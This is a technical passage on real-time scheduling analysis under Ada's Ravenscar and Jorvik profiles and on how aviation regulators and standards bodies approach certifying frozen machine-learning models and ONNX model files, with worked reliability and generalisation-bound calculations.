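- Rᵢ is the worst-case response time of task i.
- Cᵢ is its worst-case execution time, the longest it could take if it had the processor to itself.
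- Bᵢ is its blocking time, the longest that a lower-priority task can hold it up while using a protected object.
- Σⱼ adds up the terms for every task j that has a higher priority than task i.
- Tⱼ is the period of task j. If events trigger the task at irregular times, Tⱼ is the shortest possible gap between them.
- Cⱼ is the worst-case execution time of task j.
- The brackets ⌈ ⌉ round up to the next whole number.

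The rounded fraction is the number of times a higher-priority task can become due while task i is waiting or running. For example, a task with a period of 4 milliseconds can become due three times in 9 milliseconds, at 0, 4 and 8, and 9/4 rounds up to 3. Multiplying by Cⱼ gives the processor time those runs take.

The three tasks introduced at the start have times in milliseconds, and each task's deadline equals its period. Tasks with shorter deadlines get higher priorities. When no deadline is longer than its task's period, this rule meets every deadline if any assignment of fixed priorities can.

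| Task | Execution time C | Period and deadline T | Blocking B | Response time R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Navigation | 2 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Display | 3 | 12 | 0 | 10 |

The blocking comes from the display task, which uses the position data for up to 1 millisecond at the control task's priority. During that time, it can delay the navigation task too, even if the navigation task never uses the data. The display task has the lowest priority, so no other task can block it.

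No task has a higher priority than the control task, so its response time is 1 + 1 = 2. For the other two tasks, R appears on both sides of the equation. The analysis starts with the task's own execution time as a trial value, puts it into the right-hand side, and repeats the calculation with each result until the value stops changing. If the value exceeds the deadline, the analysis stops, because the task may finish late.

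For the navigation task, a trial value of 2 gives 2 + 1 + ⌈2/4⌉ × 1 = 4, and a trial value of 4 gives 4 again. The display task takes longer:

| Trial value | Time for control task | Time for navigation task | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | ⌈3/4⌉ × 1 = 1 | ⌈3/6⌉ × 2 = 2 | 3 + 1 + 2 = 6 |
| 6 | ⌈6/4⌉ × 1 = 2 | ⌈6/6⌉ × 2 = 2 | 3 + 2 + 2 = 7 |
| 7 | ⌈7/4⌉ × 1 = 2 | ⌈7/6⌉ × 2 = 4 | 3 + 2 + 4 = 9 |
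| 9 | ⌈9/4⌉ × 1 = 3 | ⌈9/6⌉ × 2 = 4 | 3 + 3 + 4 = 10 |
| 10 | ⌈10/4⌉ × 1 = 3 | ⌈10/6⌉ × 2 = 4 | 3 + 3 + 4 = 10 |

The display task therefore finishes within 10 milliseconds, and all three tasks meet their deadlines. A hand check confirms this. In the worst case for the display task, all three tasks become ready to run at time 0, and the display task runs from 3 to 4, from 5 to 6 and from 9 to 10 milliseconds.

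A quicker test adds up the share of the processor that each task needs, C/T. Here the total is 1/4 + 2/6 + 3/12, or about 0.83. If n tasks are independent, have deadlines equal to their periods, and get higher priority the shorter their periods are, a total of at most n(2^(1/n) − 1) guarantees that every task meets its deadline. This limit is about 0.78 for three tasks and falls towards 0.69 as the number of tasks grows. The example exceeds the limit even though response-time analysis shows that it is safe, so the quicker test can reject task sets that would meet all their deadlines.

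In a real system, engineers also have to include the time the scheduler takes to switch between tasks, handle the clock and respond to interrupts. The Ada standard requires suppliers to document some of these overheads. Burns and colleagues point out that the standard omits others that the analysis needs, including the time taken to switch tasks, so engineers may have to measure them.

*Resolving Availability and Run-time Integrity Conflicts in Real-Time Embedded Systems* (2025) still uses the equation as the baseline for calculating how shutting down a task that has violated an integrity rule changes the response times of the other tasks.

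### One declaration and a small run-time library

A programmer applies the whole profile with one line:

```
pragma Profile (Ravenscar);
```

*The Ravenscar and Jorvik Profiles*, a section of the Ada reference manual, defines the Ravenscar profile as 26 restrictions, a set of scheduling and locking rules, and a check for tasks that try to wait inside a protected object. The compiler rejects code that uses a forbidden feature, so nobody has to read through the program to find violations.

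Some violations depend on how the program runs. For instance, the compiler may not be able to determine whether a second task will ever try to wait at an entry where one is already waiting, which would raise an exception. Burns and colleagues suggest stricter coding rules that would let a tool rule out such violations before the program runs. If only one task can call a given entry, a second task can never wait there. If a task's last statement is an infinite loop, the task cannot terminate.

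The profile also helps with SPARK-style proofs. A tool can analyse each task separately if it assumes that shared data may change between reads. It can then prove that each task is free of runtime errors without considering every way the tasks might interleave.

Certification has to cover the run-time library as well as the application. The library for full Ada tasking is complex and has a huge number of possible states, which makes the evidence required at the highest certification levels very hard for a supplier to produce. Ravenscar needs a much smaller library. Ruiz describes one that AdaCore and the Technical University of Madrid built for the ERC32, then the European Space Agency's standard processor for spacecraft. It had fewer than 1,400 lines of Ada and around 400 of assembly code. A simple program with several tasks took up about 10 kilobytes, including the library but not the tasks'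 working memory. The tests executed every statement in the library.

Much of the saving comes from the restrictions. For example, all the tasks are known in advance, so the compiler can set aside their memory before the program starts, and the library needs no code to create tasks later or clean up after them. AdaCore has since produced a version for the newer LEON2 and LEON3 processors. SpaceWatch.Global, a space industry news site, reports that this version is pre-qualified for criticality level B under the European standards for space software.

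### Jorvik, a looser profile

Ravenscar makes some ordinary programs awkward to write. Suppose one task puts readings into a store and another takes them out. The first has to wait when the store is full, and the second when it is empty. In full Ada, a protected object with two entries handles both waits. Ravenscar allows only one entry per protected object, so Burns and colleagues use a protected object without entries and two suspension objects. Letting a task give up waiting after a time limit takes a few lines in full Ada, but under Ravenscar they need an extra task and an extra protected object.

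AdaCore's *An Introduction to Jorvik, the New Tasking Profile in Ada 2022* (2021) explains that such workarounds move complexity from the run-time library into the application, where engineers still have to analyse it. If a program needs too many of them, the restrictions no longer make it simpler.

AdaCore developed a looser profile in 2016, and it entered the standard in Ada 2022 as Jorvik. Jorvik drops six of Ravenscar's restrictions and relaxes the one on barriers, so every program that meets Ravenscar's requirements also meets Jorvik's. A protected object can have several entries, and several tasks can queue at each. A barrier can compare values, such as "the number of readings is greater than zero", but still cannot include anything that might cause a side effect or an exception. Programmers can also use delays for a length of time, the ordinary calendar clock and some features for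 which the compiler implicitly reserves memory.

Jorvik makes timing analysis harder than Ravenscar does. A task in a queue may have to wait for all the tasks ahead of it, so engineers need a limit on each queue's length, which programmers can declare. The run-time library is also slightly larger and more complex. AdaCore recommends Ravenscar for systems that need certification or formal safety analysis, and offers Jorvik for real-time and embedded systems that do not. SPARK has supported both since 2017. Unlike most of the changes that loosened SPARK, Jorvik gives up some ease of analysis to make programs easier to write.

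### What the analysis leaves open

Response-time analysis needs a worst-case execution time for every task, and the profile does not provide one. Engineers measure the time, calculate it from the code and the processor's design, or combine the two. Measurement can miss the slowest case. Ravenscar also places almost no limits on the sequential code inside each task, so code that might loop for an unpredictable time can still satisfy the profile. Developers need further restrictions to prevent this.

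An error in one task's execution time can affect other tasks. Suppose the control task sometimes takes 2 milliseconds instead of 1. Its response time rises to 3, still within its deadline of 4. But the navigation task's response time rises to 7, past its deadline of 6, and the display task is no longer guaranteed to finish within 12. Engineers can protect an important task by giving it a higher priority than its deadline would suggest, and the equation still applies. Recovering from an overrun is harder because Ravenscar leaves out the timers that full Ada provides for responding when a task runs too long.

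Execution times are much harder to establish on processors with several cores. Ravenscar assigns each task permanently to one core, but the cores still compete for memory. Khelassi, Suchert and colleagues (2026), in *Interferences within a certifiable design methodology for high-performance multi-core platforms*, modelled a Raspberry Pi 4, a small computer whose four cores share a cache (a fast store for recently used data). Each core also has a private cache, but when the shared cache discards an item, the private copy can disappear too. Work on one core may therefore slow down a task on another.

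Khelassi and colleagues trained a model to predict the slowdown. For matrix multiplication, the main operation in neural networks, the model never predicted less than the slowdown they measured while other programs deliberately overloaded the memory. The model is useful for finding vulnerable code, but response-time analysis needs an upper limit, and the worst slowdown in a set of measurements may not be the worst possible.

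The theory can contain mistakes as well. *ProsaBuddy* (Liu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) cites numerous recent reports of errors in published timing analyses, although Burns and colleagues considered the theory mature in 2017. One remedy is Prosa, a library of timing proofs that a computer can check. The tool POET uses it to produce a checkable proof with each response-time result. Writing new proofs for the lemmas in a single paper can take several weeks, even for someone who knows the system fairly well. ProsaBuddy uses language models to do part of this work.

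ISO/IEC notes that the analysis does not establish whether the deadlines suit the application. Even if the analysis is correct, a control task could meet a 4-millisecond deadline on an aircraft that needed a response in 2 milliseconds. The analysis also does not cover what a task computes. A navigation task that always reported the same position would pass if it met its deadlines, and so would a neural network that misread every runway sign. The method therefore needs little information, since engineers can state a deadline as a single number without specifying the correct output.

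## The regulators' approach: restrict how models are trained and what depends on them

Aviation regulators and aircraft companies have mostly started by restricting how developers train a model and what the aircraft relies on it for, while leaving the choice of network largely open. Under this approach, a company trains its model on the ground, freezes it before certification, and uses it only for functions whose failure would be classed as major or less severe. The company must also produce evidence about the data, the training and the tests.

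If a model kept learning in service, two aircraft of the same type could soon behave differently, and neither would be running the model the authority had approved. Training on labelled examples gives developers a correct answer to compare with each output. The limit on criticality keeps the consequences of a failure tolerable if the evidence turns out to be weaker than it looked. Supporters regard these restrictions as a cautious start and expect to revisit them as assurance methods improve.

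Most of the existing rules still apply. Engineers still assess hazards at the aircraft level, and they still follow DO-178C when developing the code that runs the model. The new rules cover the work in between, where training replaces design.

### A draft standard

The joint EUROCAE and SAE committee has been turning this position into a standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. *Toward a Machine Learning Development Lifecycle for Product Certification and Approval* (Kaakai, Dmitriev and colleagues, 2022) described the process that was to form its core.

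SAE International and EUROCAE presented the seventh draft to the FAA in August 2025. The draft applied to crewed and uncrewed aircraft and to air traffic systems on the ground. It covered only supervised learning with non-adaptive models, which do not change after training. The highest level it allowed was DAL C, or the equivalent for air traffic systems, so a company could not use the standard for any function that needed level A or B according to its hazard assessment.

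The committee left reinforcement learning to a second issue. In this method, a program tries actions, usually in a simulator, and training favours those that earn a higher score. Developers could freeze the trained model like any other, but they would not have a labelled right answer for each situation to test it against.

The standard was still unpublished in early December 2026, so the final text may differ from the seventh draft. The first SAE ballot had produced about 1,800 comments, and in August 2025 the committee was aiming for publication in June 2026. EUROCAE (2026) moved the target to the third quarter in the April 2026 issue of its magazine, although the committee had by then resolved all the comments that amounted to formal disagreement. In late October, EUROCAE's committee page, *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence*, still listed a draft, with a target of 31 December for the standard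 and June 2027 for a report on reinforcement learning.

### The machine-learning constituent

The draft's new rules apply to the machine-learning constituent, which consists of one or more models and the data processing needed to run them. Engineers treat it as a single entity for assurance. In a system that reads runway signs, the constituent might include the code that crops and rescales each camera image, the network, and the code that turns the network's output into text. These parts belong together because a network's accuracy depends on how other code prepares its inputs. If a programmer changed how that code adjusts brightness, the same weights could give worse answers.

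The committee treats a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified, or incorrect and not qualified, but the requirement that defines correctness may allow errors. If the sign reader has to read at least 98 percent of signs correctly, a network that misreads 1 percent counts as correct. The committee describes safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". In the fuel warning function, by contrast, a single wrong answer would prove that the code contained a mistake.

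### Two V cycles

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, with the steps from requirements to code going down the left side. Going up the right side, they put the pieces together and test them, comparing each level with the requirements opposite. Machine learning adds another V, and the two together form a W. For the sign reader, the work might go as follows:

1. Engineers assign requirements to the constituent, including its operational design domain, the range of conditions in which it must work. This might cover day and night, rain, and distances of up to 60 metres.
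2. They collect and label images that cover those conditions, and divide them into training, validation and test sets.
3. They choose a network and train it.
4. They check the data, the data processing and the trained model against the requirements, which completes the first V.
5. They implement the frozen model in software or hardware under the existing standards.
6. They integrate the constituent into the aircraft system and verify it there, which completes the second V.

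In the middle of the W, the model moves from the computers used for training to the much smaller ones on the aircraft. Engineers work from an ML model description, an unambiguous record of the trained model. The tools and programming languages often differ between the two environments, which can introduce small discrepancies, so engineers have to show that the implemented model keeps the performance of the trained one. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that engineers can verify this only after putting the pieces of software and hardware together.

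The W lets engineers trace the requirements to the data and the data to a particular version of the model, but it does not restore the missing link between requirements and weights. Suppose the sign reader makes mistakes at dusk. An engineer can check whether the requirements mentioned dusk and how many dusk images the training set contained, but cannot find the weights that caused the mistakes and correct them. The usual remedy is to add images and train again, which may also change how the network reads signs at noon.

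### EASA's guidance and proposed rules

EASA has been developing its own guidance alongside the standard. The main document so far, Concept Paper Issue 02 (March 2024), classifies AI systems by how they share work with people. In EASA's (2026) summary of the categories, a Level 1 system helps people gather information, analyse it or make decisions. A Level 2 system cooperates with them and may decide or act automatically under their oversight. A Level 3 system may operate with little or no real-time human involvement.

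These AI levels are separate from design assurance levels. A system that only advises a pilot is at Level 1, but it could still need a high design assurance level if wrong advice might lead to a serious accident. EASA also warns in its conference paper that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, because the person needs a realistic role, training and a workable way to override the system.

Issue 02 covers Levels 1 and 2 and is not binding. EASA can bring it into a certification project through a document called a certification review item, and Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the agency has already done this for several manufacturers. They say EASA will at first accept only models trained offline by supervised learning, and none at level A or B. A company cannot claim a lower level for a model merely because it is a small part of a larger system.

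In June 2026, EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 for comment until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which works with explicit rules or logic) and Level 3 systems. This takes EASA's exploratory guidance beyond the first issue of ED-324, but does not commit the agency to approving such systems.

EASA has also begun to turn the guidance into rules. Its Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, published in November 2025, contains detailed specifications for AI at Levels 1 and 2, drafted in response to the EU AI Act, a 2024 law that sets requirements for high-risk AI. Comments on the proposal closed in March 2026. A second proposal is meant to apply the framework to particular areas of aviation. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that EASA planned it for 2026. When Ryan (2026) described the process that September in *EASA Prepares for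 More AI in the Cockpit*, EASA had not yet responded to the comments or issued the second proposal.

The committee hopes EASA will recognise ED-324 as an acceptable means of compliance, the status DO-178C has for ordinary software. EASA wants the standard to keep covering both aircraft and air traffic systems, to address the whole development process, and to draw on experience from a wide range of projects. It has also worried that the standard would arrive too late for its rulemaking.

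### The FAA's case-by-case method

The FAA prefers to learn from individual applications before writing general rules, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues in September 2025. A company proposes a particular use, then agrees with the FAA on the necessary evidence in a document called an issue paper. In its 2024 roadmap, the FAA distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which continues to adapt. It plans to approve learned AI first, starting with low-criticality functions.

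Collins Aerospace, an American avionics company, used this method for a function that recommends a cruising altitude. A small neural network replaces an algorithm that needs a lot of computation, and the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. Collins chose a level D function so that it and the FAA could concentrate on the new kinds of evidence. The company described the network and its operational design domain, the training data and procedure, and the test results. The FAA then approved an issue paper on how such evidence could satisfy the rules.

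This was an agreement about method, and the case was unusually easy because the older algorithm can supply an expected answer for any test input. Nobody has an algorithm that defines the correct reading of every photograph of a sign. Cofer, one of this account's three authors, works for Collins.

The FAA has doubts about ED-324. It thinks the draft concentrates on the development process at the expense of evaluating the finished model. It expects companies to write requirements, and provide evidence, about several measurable characteristics of that model:

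- how closely its outputs match the expected ones;
- how it behaves inside and outside its operational design domain;
- how large its errors are likely to be;
- how much statistical confidence its outputs deserve;
- how much an output changes when the input changes slightly;
- whether the data cover the whole range of valid inputs.

The FAA has a point, because a team can follow a training process perfectly and still produce a network with an unexpected weakness. However, measurements of the finished model also have limits, because they depend on the test data. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), an American report on research done between 2021 and 2024, also expresses uncertainty throughout about how to certify these systems with confidence.

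### Proof and statistics

EASA's objectives for data management (DM) and learning (LM) mostly require records and measurements. The table classifies those that Bezzecchi and colleagues describe.

| Objective | What the company has to provide | Main kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| DM-07 and DM-08 | Data that meet stated requirements for completeness, accuracy and labelling | Review and statistics |
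| LM-02 and LM-05 | Suitable performance measures, and results on independent data that reflect operating conditions | Statistics |
| LM-03 | A record of the training tools, and qualification of those tools if the company relies on them for its case | Process records |
| LM-04 | Numerical limits on how much worse the model could do on new data | Statistical theory and tests |
| LM-06 | Evidence that converting the model for use on the aircraft has not degraded its behaviour | Comparison, by testing or proof |

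None of these objectives requires a proof of what the network computes, but a company may offer proofs as part of its evidence of robustness. For instance, it might prove that changing the brightness of a certain photograph by up to 5 percent never changes the network's reading. This proof would cover every brightness in that range, but only for that photograph. The committee has also discussed formal methods for ED-324, and a video in EUROCAE's *AI in Aviation* (2025) series covers them among other topics.

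LM-04 is the most ambitious of the objectives. Generalisation is the ability of a model to perform well on examples it did not see in training, and a generalisation bound is a mathematical limit on the loss of performance. EASA has remarked that these bounds are too loose for large networks. One of the simplest bounds shows why. With probability at least 1 − α,

true error ≤ measured error + √((ln M + ln(1/α)) / 2n)

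Here, n is the number of independent examples, and M is the number of different networks that training could have produced. A larger M makes the bound looser, because with more networks to choose from, training is more likely to find one that fits the examples by luck.

Suppose a network has a million weights of 32 bits each. M is then 2 to the power of 32 million, and ln M is about 22 million. With a million training images, the last term comes to about 3.3. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound does not limit it at all. Engineers would need over 100 billion images to bring the term down to 0.01. Researchers have found much tighter bounds, for example by accounting for how far a network can be compressed, but these are harder to calculate and to explain to an authority.

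Engineers can avoid the problem by testing the frozen network on fresh images. They are then testing only one network, so M is 1 and ln M is zero. With a million test images and 95 percent confidence, the last term falls to about 0.0012, or 0.12 percentage points. This is a good reason to freeze the model and keep the test images separate. If developers use the test images to choose between networks, M exceeds 1 and the guarantee weakens.

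Both calculations assume that the images are independent and come from the same mix of conditions that the aircraft will meet. A thousand frames of one sign, filmed in a few seconds, provide much less information than a thousand images from different flights. A test set without snow provides no evidence of how the model performs in snow. According to a report on EASA's website, companies still need research to find efficient and workable ways of meeting some of the agency's objectives.

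### Why the limit is level C

The committee justifies the limit on criticality by the uncertainty of a new technology. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that the industry has little operational experience with machine learning and no accepted assurance methods for the highest levels. More testing is unlikely to fill this gap, as a simple calculation shows.

Suppose that a function fails at random at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance that it runs for n hours without failing is e^(−λn). If it has run for n hours without a failure, engineers can reject, with 95 percent confidence, any rate that would have made this outcome less than 5 percent likely. The highest rate they cannot reject comes from the equation

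e^(−λn) = 0.05

The solution is λ = ln 20 / n, or about 3/n. Showing that the rate is no higher than one failure per 100,000 hours therefore takes about 300,000 hours without a failure.

| Target per flight hour | Associated level | Failure-free hours needed | With one aircraft flying nonstop | With 100 aircraft flying nonstop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | C | 3 × 10⁵ | 34 years | 4 months |
| 10⁻⁷ | B | 3 × 10⁷ | 3,400 years | 34 years |
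| 10⁻⁹ | A | 3 × 10⁹ | 340,000 years | 3,400 years |

A single failure raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n. If engineers then retrain the network to correct the fault, they have a new network and, strictly, should restart the test count.

These targets are for whole aircraft functions, and a design assurance level is not a failure rate. Developers of ordinary level C software can rely on evidence about its requirements, design and code instead of demonstrating a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ by testing. Much of that evidence is missing for a learned function, so its developers have to rely more on tests. The calculation suggests that tests alone might give useful support for a function at around level C, but not at level A.

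This difficulty long predates neural networks in aviation. In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA showed in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that testing for failure rates this low would take impossibly long. They considered two alternatives. One was to extrapolate from the way failures become rarer as programmers fix faults, but this too would need excessive testing. The other was to run several versions of a program written by separate teams, so that all of them would have to fail together, but nobody could show by experiment that the versions failed independently to the degree required.

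Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They used Bayesian statistics, which combine test results with what people believed before the tests. If engineers begin with no strong opinion and a program runs for t hours without failing, it has about an even chance of running for another t hours without failing. For a realistic amount of testing to make engineers confident in a failure rate of 10⁻⁹, they would have to be almost that confident before testing began. A proof or a very simple design may help justify such confidence in ordinary software, but developers of a large neural network have little to offer in place of either.

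Simulators can collect hours faster than aircraft, but the result then depends on how accurately the simulator reproduces rare conditions. A learned function is most likely to fail in conditions its developers did not think to include.

### A proposal to certify by sampling

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, are more optimistic about statistics. They propose a certification method, modelled on aviation, for all kinds of high-risk AI. A regulator first publishes an acceptable failure probability and the range of input variations that the model must tolerate. The developer then shows by sampling, which requires no access to the weights, that the model's failure probability is no higher than the limit.

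Their main example is a car's emergency braking system, which has to recognise pedestrians. The developer takes an image that the network classifies correctly and makes many randomly altered copies, for example by adding glare or noise. For each copy, a program records the highest confidence that the network gives to any wrong answer. If these scores follow a normal distribution, either directly or after a mathematical transformation, the developer fits the curve and calculates how often a score would cross the failure threshold. The developer repeats this for many images, averages the results and adds a margin for sampling error.

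The proposal is attractive because the regulator must state publicly how much failure is acceptable, and an independent laboratory can repeat the test. The estimates can also be fairly accurate. Levy and Perl cite a comparison on aircraft collision-avoidance networks of 300 neurons, which are small enough for an exact calculation. The estimates were within 1 percent of the exact probabilities and took less than 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours.

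But the limit they adopt for the braking system is one failure in a billion hours, which requires much greater accuracy. In a test on language models, the method estimated a probability of 94.44 percent when the true value was 94.61 percent. That error is small enough for many purposes, but it is more than a million times as large as one in a billion.

The normal curve is a particular problem for such rare events. One in a billion is about six standard deviations from the mean, where a sample of practical size will contain no scores. Levy and Perl test whether the scores follow the curve, but this mainly checks the middle of the distribution, where the data are. They acknowledge that some models fail even this test and so lose the formal guarantee.

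The number of images is also a problem. Levy and Perl point out that a developer can calculate it in advance from Hoeffding's inequality, which gives the same margin as the formula for a frozen network:

margin = √(ln(1/α) / 2n)

For a margin of one in a billion with 99 percent confidence, n is about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images, which would take around 73,000 years to process at a million images a second. A margin of one in a thousand would require about 2.3 million images, which is feasible. Other formulas need far fewer images when there are no failures, but they still need billions of independent images for a margin of one in a billion.

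The certificate also measures something narrower than the braking system's failure rate. It starts only from images that the network already classifies correctly, so it leaves out pedestrians that the network misses without any added glare or noise. It gives a probability per altered image, whereas the limit is per hour. At 30 frames a second, a camera records 108,000 frames an hour, and converting one figure into the other requires knowing how errors in successive frames are related and how many of them it takes to cause an accident. Levy and Perl use the braking system to demonstrate the procedure and give no measured failure rate for the system.

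Sampling of this kind could help companies support modest claims about a frozen model, such as at most one error in a thousand images under specified kinds of noise, but it gives regulators no reason to lift the limit at level C.

### How far this resembles Ravenscar

Freezing a model resembles Ravenscar's ban on creating tasks or changing their priorities while a program runs. In both cases, engineers examine the same program on the ground that later flies. Test results for a frozen neural network therefore apply to every copy of it, and an investigator with a recording of the inputs can reproduce a failure. The network also performs a fixed number of steps, which makes its running time easier to limit.

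Ravenscar's designers already had an analysis whose results hold for every permitted pattern of events, but engineers cannot calculate how often a sign reader will misread a sign, even after freezing it. They still have to estimate this from samples.

The restrictions are also harder to enforce automatically. A compiler can reject code that uses a feature outside the Ravenscar profile. A tool can check that nobody has changed a model's weights, but people have to judge whether the training images represent the airports where the aircraft will land. The limit on criticality applies to how the model is used, so the same model file could be acceptable in a system that reminds the crew which taxiway they are on and unacceptable in one that steers the aircraft.

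Conditions can change even if the model stays fixed. Airports may install signs of a new design, or a camera lens may get scratched. EASA advises authorities to ask companies how they will detect such changes and any loss of performance after deployment. Changed conditions can also cause problems for Ravenscar programs, such as when events arrive more often than engineers assumed in their analysis. But the engineers have written down that assumption as a number and can monitor it. Writing down every assumption about the images a sign reader will receive is much harder.

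Above all, the learned function stays opaque. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, considers black-box systems unsuitable where people must be able to scrutinise how a system works. The association sees no reason to accept less control or understanding of a system because it uses AI. EASA asks for explanations suited to developers and to users. For a vision system, this could be a heatmap of the parts of an image that most influenced the output. A heatmap may show that the network relied on the edge of a sign instead of the letters, but it does not tell engineers how the network will treat the next sign. Where they cannot get full insight into a model, EASA expects extra safety measures, such as a safety net, a simpler component that can override the network.

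## Restricting the model file and the code that runs it

A safety net limits the damage when a network is wrong, but engineers must also ensure that the aircraft runs the network they tested. They train a network in a framework such as PyTorch or Keras, export it to a file, and then write or generate code for the onboard computer. Each step can change what the network computes. Restricting the file and the code is the approach most like SPARK, whose designers removed features of Ada that made a program's meaning depend on the compiler.

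ONNX, a widely used format for the file, describes a trained model as a graph. Each node applies an operator, such as matrix multiplication or ReLU, and the edges carry tensors from one node to the next. A tensor is an array of numbers with any number of dimensions, such as a list, a table or a stack of tables. The ONNX specification defines the graph, the data types and the built-in operators. *The CAISAR Platform* (2025), which describes a verification tool, counts 193 built-in operators.

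### What an ONNX file leaves open

A formal semantics is a mathematical definition of what every model computes on every input. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) point out in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that ONNX does not have one. Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025) found in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* that the definitions of some operators lack critical details. An ONNX file also records the type of each number but does not specify what happens when a result is too large for that type. For example, a signed 8-bit integer ranges from −128 to 127, so one program might wrap 127 + 1 around to −128, while another might return 127.

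An ONNX file also does not fix the order of additions, and a single unit in a network may add thousands of products. Because a computer rounds after each floating-point operation, (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c).

Even well-defined operators can have conventions that programmers miss. The Reshape operator rearranges a tensor into new dimensions without changing its numbers. A zero in the requested shape normally means that the dimension keeps its old size, but it means an actual size of zero if the allowzero attribute is 1. A −1 means that the size is worked out from the other dimensions. Sá, Liquito and Caixeiro ignored both conventions in the first version of their student project, *Formal Safety Verification of ONNX Operators*, and had to correct it.

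Errors can also enter during export. *TORCHLEAN* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) explains that some exporters record only the operations that occur in one run, so the file may lack a branch that another input would have taken. A proof about the file may then not apply to the original network.

ONNX has a file checker, but it is weaker than an Ada compiler's check of the Ravenscar restrictions. According to ONNX's security documentation, a model can pass validation and still contain nodes that break the specification, and loading a model does not run the checker.

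### A safety profile for ONNX

The SONNX (Safe ONNX) working group formed in 2024 to define a safety-related profile of ONNX. Critical Software's *Dependable AI* lists Airbus, Thales, the French research organisations ONERA and CEA, and the University of Minho among its members. The group wants to meet the needs of safety-critical industries without diverging from ONNX, according to *Reconciling Implementation Performance and Confidence in Machine Learning*, the programme of a 2026 DATE conference workshop. A model that met the profile would then still be an ordinary ONNX model, as a SPARK program is still an Ada program. Roy and colleagues reported that the group had not announced a release date as of May 2026.

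The profile restricts the inputs and attributes of individual operators. An attribute is a fixed setting stored in the file, such as how far an image filter moves at each step. For each operator, the group writes a document listing ONNX's own restrictions and those the profile adds. A natural restriction would be to require explicit numbers for padding, the border that many networks add around an image, instead of letting each tool calculate them.

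The group's two papers for 2026 concentrate on giving operators and graphs an exact meaning. The code and proofs for one of them, *Verified Tensor Operators for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, accompany a submission to SAIV 2026, a symposium on verifying AI. The operator Add, which adds two tensors, goes through these stages:

1. A document describes Add in words, as a formula and through examples. For tensors A and B of the same shape, the formula is Y[i] = A[i] + B[i] at every position i.
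2. The researchers write this definition in Why3, the verification platform that SPARK's tools also use. This abstract version ignores how a computer stores tensors.
3. They write a concrete version with loops and C-style memory. A table with two rows and three columns now occupies six cells in a line, and the number in row r and column c is in cell 3r + c, counting from zero.
4. Automatic provers, with some manual help, show that the concrete version refines the abstract one. For every permitted input, the cells must hold the numbers that the abstract definition requires.
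5. Why3 extracts C code from the concrete version.

These proofs go further than SPARK's Silver level because they cover the result as well as the absence of runtime errors. They are practical because an operator such as Add has a short and complete specification. However, like SPARK's most ambitious proofs, they can depend on particular versions of the provers, and some need a person to repeat manual steps in Why3's editor.

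The proof ends at the concrete version, so engineers still have to trust the extraction and the C compiler or check them separately. They also have to read the Why3 definition and the document to check that they match. The collection covers only a small set of operators, including sigmoid (an S-shaped function), and one very small network.

The group's other paper deals with whole graphs. If two operators do not depend on each other, either can run first, so the abstract definition allows both orders. The researchers proved that their concrete version always gives the same, correct result. Critical Software proposes using the verified operators and graphs as a reference. Engineers would run a faster implementation on the same inputs and compare the answers. That would make errors easier to find, but the evidence for the faster code would again come from tests.

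Sá and colleagues used Frama-C, a tool for proving contracts on C programs, to check the C code that runs the sequence of operators in LeNet-5, a small network that reads handwritten digits. They proved all 325 conditions, which together show that the program never accesses memory out of bounds, that its 27 intermediate arrays never overlap, and that the dimensions match from layer to layer. This proof assumed that the operators met their contracts and did not check their code. Separate proofs covered the code of a few operators, including matrix multiplication. They left for later work the effects of rounding and the arithmetic of convolutions, which slide small filters across an image and account for most of LeNet-5's computation.

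### Four levels of faithfulness

Under the draft ED-324, engineers who build the deployed model from the ML model description must show semantics preservation, meaning that the deployed model keeps the properties they verified on the trained one. Valot and colleagues distinguish four levels of detail for the description.

| Level | What the description fixes | Example: adding a, b and c |
|---|---|---|
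| SL0 | The mathematical function | The exact sum |
| SL1 | The number format, and what happens when a result does not fit | All numbers are 32-bit floating point |
| SL2 | The order of every operation, and the approximation used for functions such as the exponential | Add a and b, then add c |
| SL3 | The use of the processor's registers and arithmetic units, and the rounding rule | Round a + b to 32 bits before adding c |

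ONNX roughly reaches SL0 but not SL1. Trained and deployed models that match at SL3 give bit-for-bit identical outputs, so every test result for one also holds for the other. To achieve this, engineers would have to reconstruct how the training framework does its arithmetic, reproduce it on the aircraft's computer, and repeat the work for each new framework version. Valot and colleagues instead allow the two models to differ slightly and calculate how large the difference may be.

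Let f(x) be the right answer for input x, f₁(x) the trained model's answer and f₂(x) the deployed model's answer. Suppose the requirement is that the deployed model's error never exceeds R on the test inputs. By the triangle inequality,

|f(x) − f₂(x)| ≤ |f(x) − f₁(x)| + |f₁(x) − f₂(x)|

If the trained model's largest error is E, and the two models never differ by more than ε, the deployed model's error is at most E + ε. It therefore meets the requirement whenever

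ε ≤ R − E

The engineers who implement the model only have to check that the outputs of the two models differ by no more than ε, so they don't need to know the right answers.

The rule applies less directly to a network that chooses between classes. If a sign reader gives "E" a score of 7.01 and "F" a score of 7.00, a tiny discrepancy can change the reading. Valot and colleagues therefore recalculate the accuracy for several values of ε and choose one that keeps accuracy above the required minimum.

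### A helicopter weight estimator

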